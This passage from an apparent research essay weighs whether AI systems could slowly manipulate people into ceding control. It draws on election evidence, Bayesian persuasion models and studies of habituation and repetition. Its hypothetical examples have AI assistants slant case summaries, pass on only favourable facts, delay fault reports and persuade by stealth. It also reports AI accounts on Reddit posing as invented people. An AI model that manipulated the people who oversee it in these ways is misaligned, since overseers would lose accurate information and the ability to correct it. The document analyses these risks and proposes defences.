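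Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after defying Parliament, and later kings gave up power with such examples in mind. This seriously weakens the analogy, because the theory depends on a case in which rulers lost power without force. The commenter thought the French court was a closer parallel. It read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions because few writers were as witty, and some kings and aristocrats were sincerely persuaded by writers who argued for giving more power to the people. With AI, though, wit would no longer be scarce. If groups defending human control paid for 1% of all AI-written content, they might still produce enough to compete for everyone's attention.

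Kulveit's answer on culture is stronger. The critic expects human customers to keep culture friendly to humans by choosing what to buy, but Kulveit points out that culture largely determines what customers want. The critic replies that people would own the AI systems that produce the culture. Ownership would help only if the owners used it to protect human influence, and most media owners today mainly want an audience.

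Much of the remaining disagreement is about how big a disadvantage it is to keep people in charge. Suppose two companies start out equal, and one of them insists on human control. If this shrinks it by a fifth once, perhaps because of research to make its AI trustworthy, its share of their combined business falls from 50% to 44% and stays there. If it instead falls 5% further behind its rival every year because people have to approve decisions, its share is 26% after 20 years and 7% after 50.

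The critical essay predicts little lasting disadvantage, because an owner could tell an aligned AI to make as much money as possible and never check in. Duvenaud thinks competition would still produce a race to the bottom even if everyone had a perfectly aligned personal AI. In the essay's solution, people keep ownership by giving up day-to-day oversight, so it works only if they are right to trust the AI.

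Jedlička objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both describe a society that barely fights back. In their accounts, feedback loops always make the danger worse, although people have often organised against disruptive technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Workers displaced by AI are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so a single worldwide decline is unlikely. These are good reasons to expect conflict, but Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it.

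### Who would have to be stopped

If one AI is manipulating people into giving it control, its operators can in principle shut it down or retrain it. In gradual disempowerment, no single AI is responsible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. If insurers let AI decide claims, for example, shutting down one insurer's AI would send its customers to another insurer. A remedy would have to bind all the competitors at once, for example through a law requiring human approval of claims, or through a treaty if the competitors were states.

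The two explanations also predict different behaviour in the benefits office. If the office delegates to save money, it should hand over the tasks that AI does cheaply and accurately, and do so about as quickly even if the assistant gives staff only a score. If the assistant's slanted summaries are responsible, the office should hand over more than the assistant's record justifies, and delegation should slow down when managers switch to an assistant trained without regard to whether caseworkers agreed with it.

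An agency with 200 branches could test this by assigning the two assistants at random and comparing how much authority each had gained after three years. The comparison would detect manipulation by the office assistant but not a change in the wider culture, because caseworkers in all 200 branches would see the same AI-written news and entertainment at home.

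## The case that slow manipulation would fail

An AI could have every incentive to manipulate people and still fail. Sceptics mostly accept the laboratory finding that AI systems are persuasive, but they doubt that this skill has much effect on people who are suspicious, busy and surrounded by others trying to persuade them of something else.

### How people resist persuasion

The psychological part of the case comes mainly from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who set it out for general readers in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He and several colleagues had earlier used the term epistemic vigilance for the mental checks people apply to what others tell them. They argue from evolution that if listeners believed everything, speakers would lie whenever it benefited them, and listeners would eventually do better by ignoring what they were told. Human communication has survived, so they conclude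 that listeners must have some way of filtering out harmful messages.

Mercier describes several such filters. People compare a claim with what they already believe and tend to reject it if it doesn't fit, unless the speaker offers a good argument or has a record of being right. They also discount claims from speakers whose interests conflict with their own. In his view, people who are tired or distracted fall back on what they already believed rather than becoming gullible.

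Political campaigns have a poor record of changing votes, as this account predicts. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigns, and their best estimate of the average effect of contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Many people are also wary of AI in particular. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a March 2026 Marist University survey in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterm elections.

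Vigilance is weaker when people have little to check a message against. A caseworker who hears that an AI should run the housing department can compare the idea with her existing opinions about who should govern. When she reads in an AI assistant's summary that a claimant missed three appointments, she has never met the claimant and nothing about the claim is implausible. She also has little reason to doubt the source, because the assistant has usually been right and has no visible stake in the outcome. Mercier's filters would therefore protect her opinions about AI better than her habits in using it.

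### The attention bottleneck

A message also has to reach people before it can persuade them. As Simon notes, researchers who run persuasion experiments can solve this problem by paying participants to talk to the AI. But a political campaign has to interrupt people who would rather be doing something else.

Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. With $1 million, a campaign could persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people with AI, compared with 10,000 by traditional methods. The gain is modest even though AI makes the conversation itself almost free, presumably because much of the money still goes on getting people to listen.

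Some campaigns in the 2026 US midterms tried to solve the problem with AI chatbots that text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns load the chatbots with approved material, and that the chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who used them in his campaign, called himself "personally pretty against AI".

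In one campaign, according to Tadepalli, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if every reply led to a conversation as effective as those in Simon's largest study, which moved people by about 10 points out of 100, the average shift across all the targeted voters would be 0.17 points. Making the AI twice as persuasive would raise that average to 0.34 points, while getting half the voters to talk to the original AI would raise it to 5 points.

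Most people ignore texts from human volunteers too, so the low response is at least partly due to the medium. The low response supports Simon's argument about attention, but it isn't evidence that the chatbots were bad at persuading the people who answered.

The obvious reply to Simon is that a trusted assistant is unlike an unsolicited text or advert. Tadepalli calls the laboratory setting "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, read long and coherent messages, and trust the AI by default. Those conditions are rare in an election campaign but normal for anyone who consults an AI assistant every day. Tadepalli also deliberately leaves out AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations, as in the newsfeed thought experiment.

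Sceptics can still point out that users choose what to discuss. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet hasn't asked whether AI should have more authority. The AI would have to wait for the subject to come up or use stealth persuasion, which means slipping persuasion into conversations about other things without disclosing it. The benefits assistant doesn't have this problem, because the decision it would influence is the one the caseworker has asked about.

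Simon also reports that in the study of more than 42,000 people, tailoring answers to a person's attitudes and demographics did little to make them more persuasive, whereas including more facts and training the model to persuade both helped. This weakens the case for slow influence, because an AI's ability to treat each person differently may matter less than proponents of that case assume. But two years of someone's conversations reveal much more than a few facts about their age and politics, so the result doesn't rule out that tailoring would help more after long acquaintance.

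### The 2026 midterm elections

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now. He looked first at the 2026 midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Deck (2026) gives the same total in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* and puts it at more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 election cycle, which implies that campaigns spent about $60,000 in that cycle.

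Republicans were responsible for about 90% of the AI-generated political advertising, and they lost badly. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat in Texas even though he was one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, which are AI-made footage of things that never happened.

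The spending figure is a minimum. Tadepalli takes it from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. The project finds AI ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for AI visuals, according to its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). By early September it had found 164 ads, 69% of which carried no disclaimer. This method is likely to miss ads in which human actors perform an AI-written script.

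It is harder to tell whether the ads worked. Total ad spending for the cycle passed $7 billion, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the known AI ads made up less than 3% of it. If AI-generated ads were twice as persuasive as ordinary ones, the extra effect on the election would be the same as that of about 3% more advertising, which nobody could detect in the results. Republicans might have lost by the same margin whether or not the ads worked.

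Tadepalli's most ambitious test compares the election results with the polls. If AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, he reasons, the side that sent most of them should have beaten its polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is good evidence against a large late swing caused by AI, but much weaker evidence against slow influence, because a change that builds up over two years would affect both the polls and the votes and leave no gap between them.

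The ads also differ from what produced the striking laboratory results. A generated video is mainly a cheaper advert, whereas those results come from conversations, which Simon reports were 41–52% more effective than single static messages. In a separate study during the American, Canadian and Polish elections, conversations with AI had several times the effect of typical political ads, though that could still be a small effect if typical ads have almost none.

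Campaign professionals' opinions don't settle whether the ads worked. Before the election, The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reported that strategists and experts thought the ads seemed effective. Tadepalli reports that campaigns acknowledged afterwards that the ads hadn't been very effective. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning to use AI and had a lot left to try. These opinions may be biased, since a losing campaign has reason to blame its tools and anyone selling campaign services has reason to promise that the tools will improve.

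### Influence operations and missing traces

Covert propaganda also offers evidence, because the people behind it have few scruples and plenty of motivation. In 2024, OpenAI published its first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five it covered scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also mentions that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

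However, successful covert influence would leave few traces. Suppose 50 operations are clumsy and 50 are skilful, and investigators catch 80% of the clumsy ones but only 10% of the skilful ones. They would find 40 clumsy operations and 5 skilful ones, and conclude that nearly nine in ten operations were clumsy.

Anyone who argues that effective manipulation would be invisible can't treat the absence of visible manipulation as evidence that it is happening. They need another way to detect it, such as auditing AI assistants for slanted answers.

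Linch describes one covert test that did produce measurable results. Researchers in Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that the same model, GPT-4o, wrote in the forum's style, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile.

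The two rankings measure different things, but they suggest that laboratory tests can understate what an AI does when it is free to lie. The test also fits Simon's account, because people on the forum had asked for arguments and were already paying attention.

Linch still thinks that current AI systems beat professionals at persuasion in the laboratory but probably not in the world. Linch is moderately uncertain about this, and gives more weight to an overall impression of AI's real-world effects than to the experiments. That impression is reasonable for elections and social media, where many people are looking for signs of AI persuasion, but less reliable for a caseworker's interactions with her software, which hardly anyone is checking.

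### Rivals, journalists and departing customers

Even if one person fails to notice manipulation, others may notice and have reasons to expose it. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026), citing a Washington Post report, says that Democrats largely avoided AI ads in the midterms and used the Republican ones to argue that Republicans didn't care about the truth. AI companies also have a commercial reason to expose each other's failures. If a benefits office used one company's AI to summarise files, it could send one file in every hundred to a competitor's system and ask what the first summary had left out.

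This check works best if the systems make different mistakes. Suppose each of three systems has a 20% chance of missing the absent hospital letter. All three will miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2^3) if their mistakes are unrelated, but could miss it 20% of the time if they share a blind spot. Rival systems may well share a bias without colluding, because their developers train them on much of the same text and often reward them for answers that people like. If every supplier trained its assistant to win caseworkers' agreement, buying a second one would help very little.

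Independent journalists can investigate what users can't see, and the Wesleyan researchers relied partly on journalists' reports to find AI ads. But the news can also become less trustworthy. Deck also points to an investigation by Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site, which asked whether AI bots were running several local news websites. On one of them, at least three journalists were credited with stories they hadn't written. The investigation shows that reporters can uncover such cases, but it took months, and readers who get their news through an AI assistant might never see the result.

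Customers can also leave, which gives companies a reason to keep their assistants honest. The option to leave protects people best against manipulation that annoys them. The newsfeed AI learned to make its readers more satisfied, so they would have been more likely to leave an honest competitor than to leave the newsfeed. Employees often can't leave, because their employer chose the software.

### Slow institutions

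An AI could also persuade people without changing how their organisation works. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society but argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. They regard institutions as an important source of stability, but one that needs serious reform. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without being separate species with their own intentions.

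Applied to manipulation, their argument implies that an AI which had won over every caseworker would still have to wait for budgets, procurement rules, unions and legislation. This delay would give operators more time to replace it. Assuming, as before, a 50% chance of replacement each year, the AI's chance of surviving a campaign falls from about 3% over five years to 0.1% over ten.

But a slow process is part of the gradual hypothesis, and institutions that are slow to give authority away may be just as slow to take it back. Nor are they always slow to give it away, as the two-year timetable in the United Arab Emirates shows.

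Institutions react fastest to obvious abuses. In 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in an artificial voice resembling President Biden's. Within days, the US communications regulator banned AI-generated voices in such calls (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*). Regulators would have no such event to react to if an assistant left letters out of case files.

### How long the limits might last

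All this evidence concerns existing systems. OpenAI's first report on influence operations and the Zurich test both involved models from several generations ago. If Linch is right that superhuman persuasion could arrive soon, manipulation that fails in 2026 might still work in 2030.

Sceptics could answer that greater skill at arguing won't help an AI that nobody is listening to. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as skill. Simon treats getting attention as a separate problem, but Linch's broader idea of persuasion includes it, so a superhuman persuader in Linch's sense might be good at that too. A system that had improved only at debate would still need to get people's attention, unless they had already come to consult it before every decision.

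## Whether selected true information can mislead a careful reasoner

Someone who consults an AI assistant before every decision already gives it the attention that is hard for campaign chatbots to get. She may feel safe if the assistant never states anything false and she carefully weighs what it tells her. Economists have worked out that this protects her fairly well if she knows how the assistant chooses what to pass on, but badly if she doesn't.

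In these models, a careful reasoner is someone who revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A caseworker who sees a 10% chance that a claimant is hiding income puts the odds at 1 to 9. When she learns of an unexplained cash deposit, she asks how much more common such deposits are among people who hide income than among people who don't. This number is the likelihood ratio, and she multiplies the odds by it:

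new odds = old odds × P(fact if the claim is true) / P(fact if the claim is false)

If the deposits are twice as common among people who hide income as among people who don't, the odds become 2 to 9, a chance of about 18%. A fact that is equally likely whether or not someone hides income has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

### A prosecutor who has to tell the truth

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both initially think the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, but he must by law report everything he finds. The judge knows how he designed the investigation, and why. She convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

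Without an investigation, the judge would acquit all 100 defendants, and with one that always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Anyone it incriminates is 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

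The prosecutor can't change the judge's average belief. Out of 100 cases, she ends up at 50% in 60 and at zero in the other 40, which averages 30%, where she began. The same is true of any investigation whose design she knows, because if she expected the evidence to make her more confident on average, she would have reason to be more confident already. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this averaging constraint is the only limit that Bayes' rule puts on the person who supplies the information.

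The limit is strict, though. If the judge's beliefs have to average 30%, she can reach 50% in at most 60 cases out of 100. Likewise, an official who sees a 10% chance that an AI could safely run her department, and who would hand it over at 50%, will reach that point at most 20% of the time. Splitting the campaign into a thousand small steps doesn't help the AI, because the constraint applies at every step and the chance that her belief ever reaches 50% is still at most 20%. Another form of communication wouldn't help either, since Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that the sender's gain in their model is an upper bound on what any communication could achieve with the same people.

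The slanted investigation even makes the judge's beliefs more accurate. Her average belief in guilt rises to 50% for guilty defendants and falls to about 21% for innocent ones. But her verdicts are no more accurate. She is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone, and all her mistakes are now convictions of innocent people.

The prosecutor gains because the verdict is all or nothing. Suppose a benefits office gave its AI assistant 30% of the claims when the office was 30% confident in the assistant, and 50% when it was 50% confident. An assistant that wanted more claims couldn't gain on average by choosing what to reveal, because the claims it gained from good news would balance those it lost from bad news. If the office instead makes one yes-or-no decision about its whole caseload, the assistant has a threshold to aim for.

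The example also depends on a law that stops the prosecutor from hiding results he dislikes. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) found that concern for reputation generally doesn't constrain a sender, such as an AI assistant, in the same way. A patient sender can do as well as one with a binding rule only if later receivers can check its past reports perfectly and its best rule always gives the same message in the same situation. The prosecutor's rule doesn't meet the second condition, since it incriminates some innocent defendants and clears others.

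### What timing adds

A sender who learns things before the receiver does can also choose when to report them. The standard example is from *Beeps* (Ely, 2017). A worker wants to stop and read his email once he thinks it likely enough that some has arrived. His employer wants him to keep working, and controls whether the computer beeps to signal new email.

Suppose emails arrive at random, once an hour on average, and the worker stops when he thinks it more than 50% likely that one is waiting. If the computer never beeps, he stops after about 42 minutes. If it beeps as soon as an email arrives, he works for 60 minutes on average, because he knows that no email has come until he hears a beep. Formulas in Ely's online appendix give 70 minutes if the computer beeps for only three emails in four, chosen at random. The employer does best if the computer beeps for every email 42 minutes late. Until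 he hears a beep, the worker then knows only that no email had arrived 42 minutes ago, so his belief that one is waiting climbs to 50% and stays there, and he works for about 102 minutes on average.

Every beep is accurate, and the worker knows about the delay. An assistant could report its own faults in the same way. If an office would return to manual checks once it thought a serious fault was more likely than not, accurate but late reports would delay that return.

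Delaying news helps the sender in this example, but having to produce evidence slowly does not. *Slow persuasion* (Escudé and Sinander, 2023) studies a sender who can release only a little information at a time, as when a company's evidence that a project is sound builds up over months. In one of its examples, the project brings a benefit of 3 to both sides if it is sound, and costs the sender 1 and the decision-maker 2. The decision-maker therefore goes ahead only when she is at least two-thirds confident that it is sound.

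Suppose she begins with one-third confidence that the project is sound. A sender with no speed limit would reveal everything, and the project would go ahead one time in three. A sender that can produce evidence only very slowly stops as soon as her confidence reaches two-thirds, because further evidence might reverse her decision. Her confidence ends at either zero or two-thirds, so by the averaging constraint the project goes ahead half the time, and a third of the projects that go ahead are unsound. The slow sender still does worse by its own standards than a fast one, because it also loses when projects fail. Escudé and Sinander prove that a tighter speed limit never helps the sender, whatever the two sides want.

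Other models differ on whether small steps are a good strategy. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* concludes that an adviser with a strong bias towards delay releases information gradually if it can't commit to a future plan. Chen (2026) shows that the choice between gradual and one-off disclosure can depend on how much risk the sender will accept about when the other side stops. Hébert and Zhong (2026), in *Engagement Maximization*, study a platform that tries to keep the attention of someone with a limited capacity to process information. The platform's best strategy is to send rare but decisive signals, which is nearly the opposite of moving people in steps too small to alarm them. Theory therefore gives a manipulator no general reason to prefer small steps against people who know the rule.

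### Ten true facts out of twenty

All these models assume that the receiver understands how the sender produces its information. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a review of the field, makes this assumption explicit. Most of the judge's protection against being misled comes from it. If she believed the prosecutor's investigation was infallible, the prosecutor could design it to incriminate all 100 defendants, and she would convict them all. Her average belief in guilt would rise from 30% to 100%.

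The same thing can happen slowly and without any false statement. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that her office's assistant could safely decide claims alone. The assistant's first year produced twenty relevant facts, ten favourable and ten unfavourable. For example, it dealt well with a rush of claims in March but misread a tenancy agreement in May. Each favourable fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and each unfavourable one has the inverse, about 0.83. If she hears all twenty, they cancel out, and she stays at 10%.

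Now suppose the assistant writes her weekly briefing and passes on only the ten favourable facts, one a week. Her odds rise by a factor of 1.2^10, or about 6.2, from 1:9 to about 0.69:1, which is a probability of 41%. The first fact moves her by 1.8 percentage points and the last, the largest step, by 4.3. Fifteen more favourable facts of the same strength would take her past 90%.

She would also reach 41% if she read all ten facts in one morning, because Bayes' rule multiplies the same ratios whatever the schedule. Slow delivery could help the assistant only through psychology, if people are less likely to wonder what is missing when they receive one fact a week than when they receive ten at once.

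Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly treats "the assistant told me that it coped well in March" as equivalent to "it coped well in March". That holds only if the assistant would have told her just as readily that it had coped badly. With a ratio of 1.2 for favourable facts and its inverse for unfavourable ones, a typical fact is favourable 6 times in 11 if the assistant is safe and 5 times in 11 if it isn't. If a year produces 100 such facts, at least ten will almost certainly be favourable in either case. If the assistant always picks ten favourable facts from that many, hearing them should hardly move her estimate from 10%.

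General suspicion only partly corrects her estimate. If she guesses that the assistant has held back five unfavourable facts, her estimate will be about 22%, still more than double the 10% she would reach with the full record. To reach 10%, she has to know how many facts are missing, or at least how many the assistant had to choose from.

### Silence as evidence

Economists have argued that a careful reasoner should be able to work out what is being withheld. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently analysed sellers who can't lie about their goods but can keep quiet about them. They found that a seller facing sceptical buyers ends up revealing everything, a result now known as unravelling.

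Suppose a supplier has tested its assistant and given it a grade from 1 to 10. It can publish the grade or say nothing. If buyers assumed that a silent supplier had the average grade, 5.5, every supplier with a 6 or better would publish. Silence would then mean a grade between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so suppliers with a 4 or a 5 would publish too. That would leave grades 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so suppliers with a 3 would publish, and then those with a 2. Only suppliers with a 1 would have nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers can read silence as the worst possible grade.

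In the briefing example, a manager who knew there were twenty facts would count each missing one as unfavourable and return to 10%. Unravelling also suggests a practical defence, which is to require the sender to keep a standard record, such as an error rate for every month, and to treat a missing month as a bad one.

The argument works less well for summaries. Buyers can assume the worst from silence only if they know that the supplier has a grade and could easily publish it. A summary is meant to leave most things out, and a caseworker who assumed the worst about every omission would have to read the whole file. Because space is limited, a slanted assistant that omits an inconvenient letter looks the same to the caseworker as an honest one that omits an irrelevant letter.

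### How well people allow for what they can't see

People often fail to draw the right conclusion from silence, even when it is informative. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would react, and how much they withheld closely followed those predictions. If ordinary players can judge how much they can withhold without arousing suspicion, an AI that has learned from millions of conversations probably can too.

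A receiver in that game has to guess the sender's strategy. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, removed this difficulty by telling participants the rule for selecting what they would see and making them answer questions about it before they started. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more the closer they came to the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed. If there were fewer than three of these, it also showed some from the other side.

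In one round, a participant who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be 50, 70 or 90, so she should have counted each as 70, which gives an average of 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The median answer was 120. In a control group, whose screens showed a 70 in place of each hidden number, the median was 110, so people could do the arithmetic when no numbers were hidden.

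The answers of 60% of participants mostly fitted either the correct method or a plain average of the visible numbers. Six practice tasks with feedback made no measurable difference, but a short reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut the error by about half. When Enke made the calculation more laborious but left the hidden numbers just as easy to infer, people neglected those numbers more. These results suggest that many participants could have corrected for the missing numbers but never thought of them.

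This is good evidence that knowing a selection rule is not enough to protect people from it. The sessions lasted under an hour and used abstract numbers, and an experienced caseworker may have a better sense of what a file usually contains. But she has more to do than the participants did, and Enke's results on laborious calculations suggest this would make her worse at remembering what is missing. She also gets less feedback, since nobody tells her about the hospital letter she never saw. A line at the foot of each summary giving the number and type of documents it leaves out might work like the on-screen reminder.

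Selection can also happen without anyone planning it. In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) ran an investment game in which people could learn from others' results. They found strong selection neglect, which made people too optimistic, and the bias grew when the others were more sophisticated. A plausible reason is that skilled investors turn down bad projects, so the results people see look better than the full set of available projects. Councils deciding whether to adopt an AI system face a similar problem if they learn mostly from councils that adopted it, especially if those councils chose carefully. They could become overconfident even if every published result were accurate and no AI had influenced anyone.

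### What the models leave out

Kamenica distinguishes influence through information from influence through incentives or through making an action easier. The judge in the courtroom example learns about the defendant but never changes her mind about what justice requires. An AI might also change what people want, as the newsfeed AI did with its readers. Suppose the official with the 10% belief came to care more about speed and less about errors, and would now hand over her department at 30% confidence instead of 50%. Selected evidence could then persuade her up to 33% of the time instead of 20%. If her threshold fell to 10%, she would hand it over without any new evidence.

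The models also need a list of the possible states of the world, such as guilty and innocent, before anyone communicates. Tadepalli (2022) asked in *Bayesian Persuasion?* whether the theory could help people learn safely from persuasive AI. One commenter replied that writing such a list is practically impossible in most cases, and thought that getting an AI to be truthful at all, which the theory assumes, was a much bigger challenge. Another reply was that an AI might get the judge to do something other than update by Bayes' rule. The averaging constraint would not apply to an AI that could do this or could lie without being caught.

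Limited attention mostly makes the receiver worse off. The judge takes in everything the prosecutor reports, but a caseworker with forty files has to let someone or something choose what she reads. Asking for the full record doesn't get her around that selection if she has no time to read it.

Rival senders can improve the manager's position, and Kamenica lists models with several senders among the main extensions of the theory. If a second system reported the ten unfavourable facts, her estimate would return to 10%. If it left out the same facts as the first, her estimate would stay at 41%, and she might be more confident in it because two systems had agreed.

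## Whether people notice slow change

A careful reasoner reaches the same belief at any pace, so an AI gains by manipulating people slowly only if real people are worse at noticing slow change or less inclined to object to it. Writers often illustrate this with a story about a frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in cool water while someone heats it to boiling.

Biologists reject the boiling frog story. The Philippine Star's *Are People Like Frogs?* (2007) quotes the zoologist Victor Hutchison, who called it "definitely an urban myth". But the story has a basis in German experiments. In 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz, who was looking for the location of the soul, heated a frog whose brain he had removed, and it stayed where it was. An intact frog became uneasy at 25°C and struggled in vain to get out until it died at 42°C, according to an account quoted in Today I Found Out's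 *Will a Frog Actually Allow Itself to be Boiled Alive*.

Goltz heated the water by nearly 4°C a minute. Heinzmann (1872) and Fratscher (1875) later heated it far more slowly and reported that intact frogs didn't try to leave. In two of Fratscher's trials, the water took about two and a quarter hours to warm from 20°C to about 37°C. In a third, he turned up the flame partway through, and the frog became agitated and tried to escape.

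According to Hutchison, a frog in water that warms by about 1°C a minute becomes more and more active and jumps out if it can. In 2018, researchers in São Paulo heated bullfrogs in a dry container. All 15 normally hydrated frogs left, at about the same body temperature however fast the container warmed, but eight of 15 severely dehydrated frogs stayed and died. Even the slowest heating in that experiment was a little faster than Fratscher's, so it doesn't quite refute him. But the popular story is wrong about ordinary slow heating. It is also wrong that a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, because the water would kill it first.

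Goltz's intact frog is a better warning about AI than the frog in the story, because it noticed the heat and still died when it couldn't get out. Similarly, the managers of a benefits office that has lost its experienced staff could see exactly what had happened and be unable to go back to the old way of working. But frogs are poor evidence about people, in whom psychologists have studied several separate mechanisms.

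### Getting used to a signal

Habituation is one of the best-established findings in psychology, and even sea slugs show it. In the experiment closest to the frog story, in 1969, Michael Davis and Allan Wagner played rats hundreds of tones and then tested how strongly they startled at a loud one of 120 decibels. Rats that had heard gradually louder tones startled less than rats that had heard either the 120-decibel tone all along or the same mixture of tones in random order. For this reflex, a gradual increase weakened the response more than repetition alone did.

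People habituate to warnings on their screens. Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to study people's responses to computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell, though it partly recovered overnight. In a three-week experiment on people's own phones, users heeded fewer and fewer warnings about apps that requested access to private data. The decline was much slower when the appearance of the warnings kept changing.

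A benefits office that put "check the original file" at the top of every AI summary should expect the same. The caseworkers would soon stop noticing the line, and changing its design or removing it for a week would bring back some of their attention. Habituation to a warning is more dangerous than habituation to a voice or a face, because the warning exists to make people check. But habituation mostly affects signals that turn out not to matter. Animals often respond more strongly to a repeated stimulus that hurts them, and a caseworker who had once sent a client to the wrong care home because of a bad summary would probably read the next warning.

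### Liking and believing what is familiar

Repetition can also make people like something more. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported experiments in which people saw invented words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers, some once and others as many as 25 times. They gave more favourable ratings to the ones they had seen more often, although they had learned nothing else about them. Zajonc called this the mere exposure effect.

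The finding has held up well. Robert Bornstein's 1989 review of 208 experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But Matthew Montoya and colleagues (2017) pooled 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rose with exposure, levelled off and then fell. Zajonc's material was also neutral. In experiments by Philip Brickman and colleagues (1972), people who disliked something at the start tended to dislike it more after seeing or hearing it repeatedly. Mere exposure might therefore lead an indifferent caseworker to like an AI assistant more, and a hostile one to dislike it more.

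Repetition affects belief as well. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, whether they were true or false. Ratings of new statements didn't rise. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and a 2010 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Alice Dechêne and colleagues estimated its size at about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

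Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times and found that the second exposure raised belief most, with each later one adding less. The increase was logarithmic, so going from one exposure to two had roughly the same effect as going from ten to twenty. An AI that repeated a claim every day for years would therefore not raise belief by 0.4 SD each time.

The illusory truth effect is weaker when repetitions are spaced out, too. In an experiment by Emma Henderson and colleagues (2021), people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale if they saw them again immediately, but by only 0.14 points after a month. Someone who wanted to exploit the effect would do better with a burst of repetition than with a slow campaign. People also have to find the claim at least somewhat plausible. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2018)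 found that repetition did not increase belief in the statement that the earth is a perfect square.

Repeating an argument can eventually provoke resistance. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty (1979) played people the same persuasive message one, three or five times. Agreement was highest after three hearings. Listeners had fewer objections at first, presumably because they understood the arguments better, and more once they were tired of the message. An AI could delay this boredom by wording each repetition differently, as advertisers do, but the more often it returned to the subject, the harder it would be to avoid looking as if it was trying to persuade.

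### Small requests before large ones

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two experiments on what salespeople call getting a foot in the door. In the first, they telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked them a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later they asked the same women to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to list every product in their cupboards. About 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who got only the large request.

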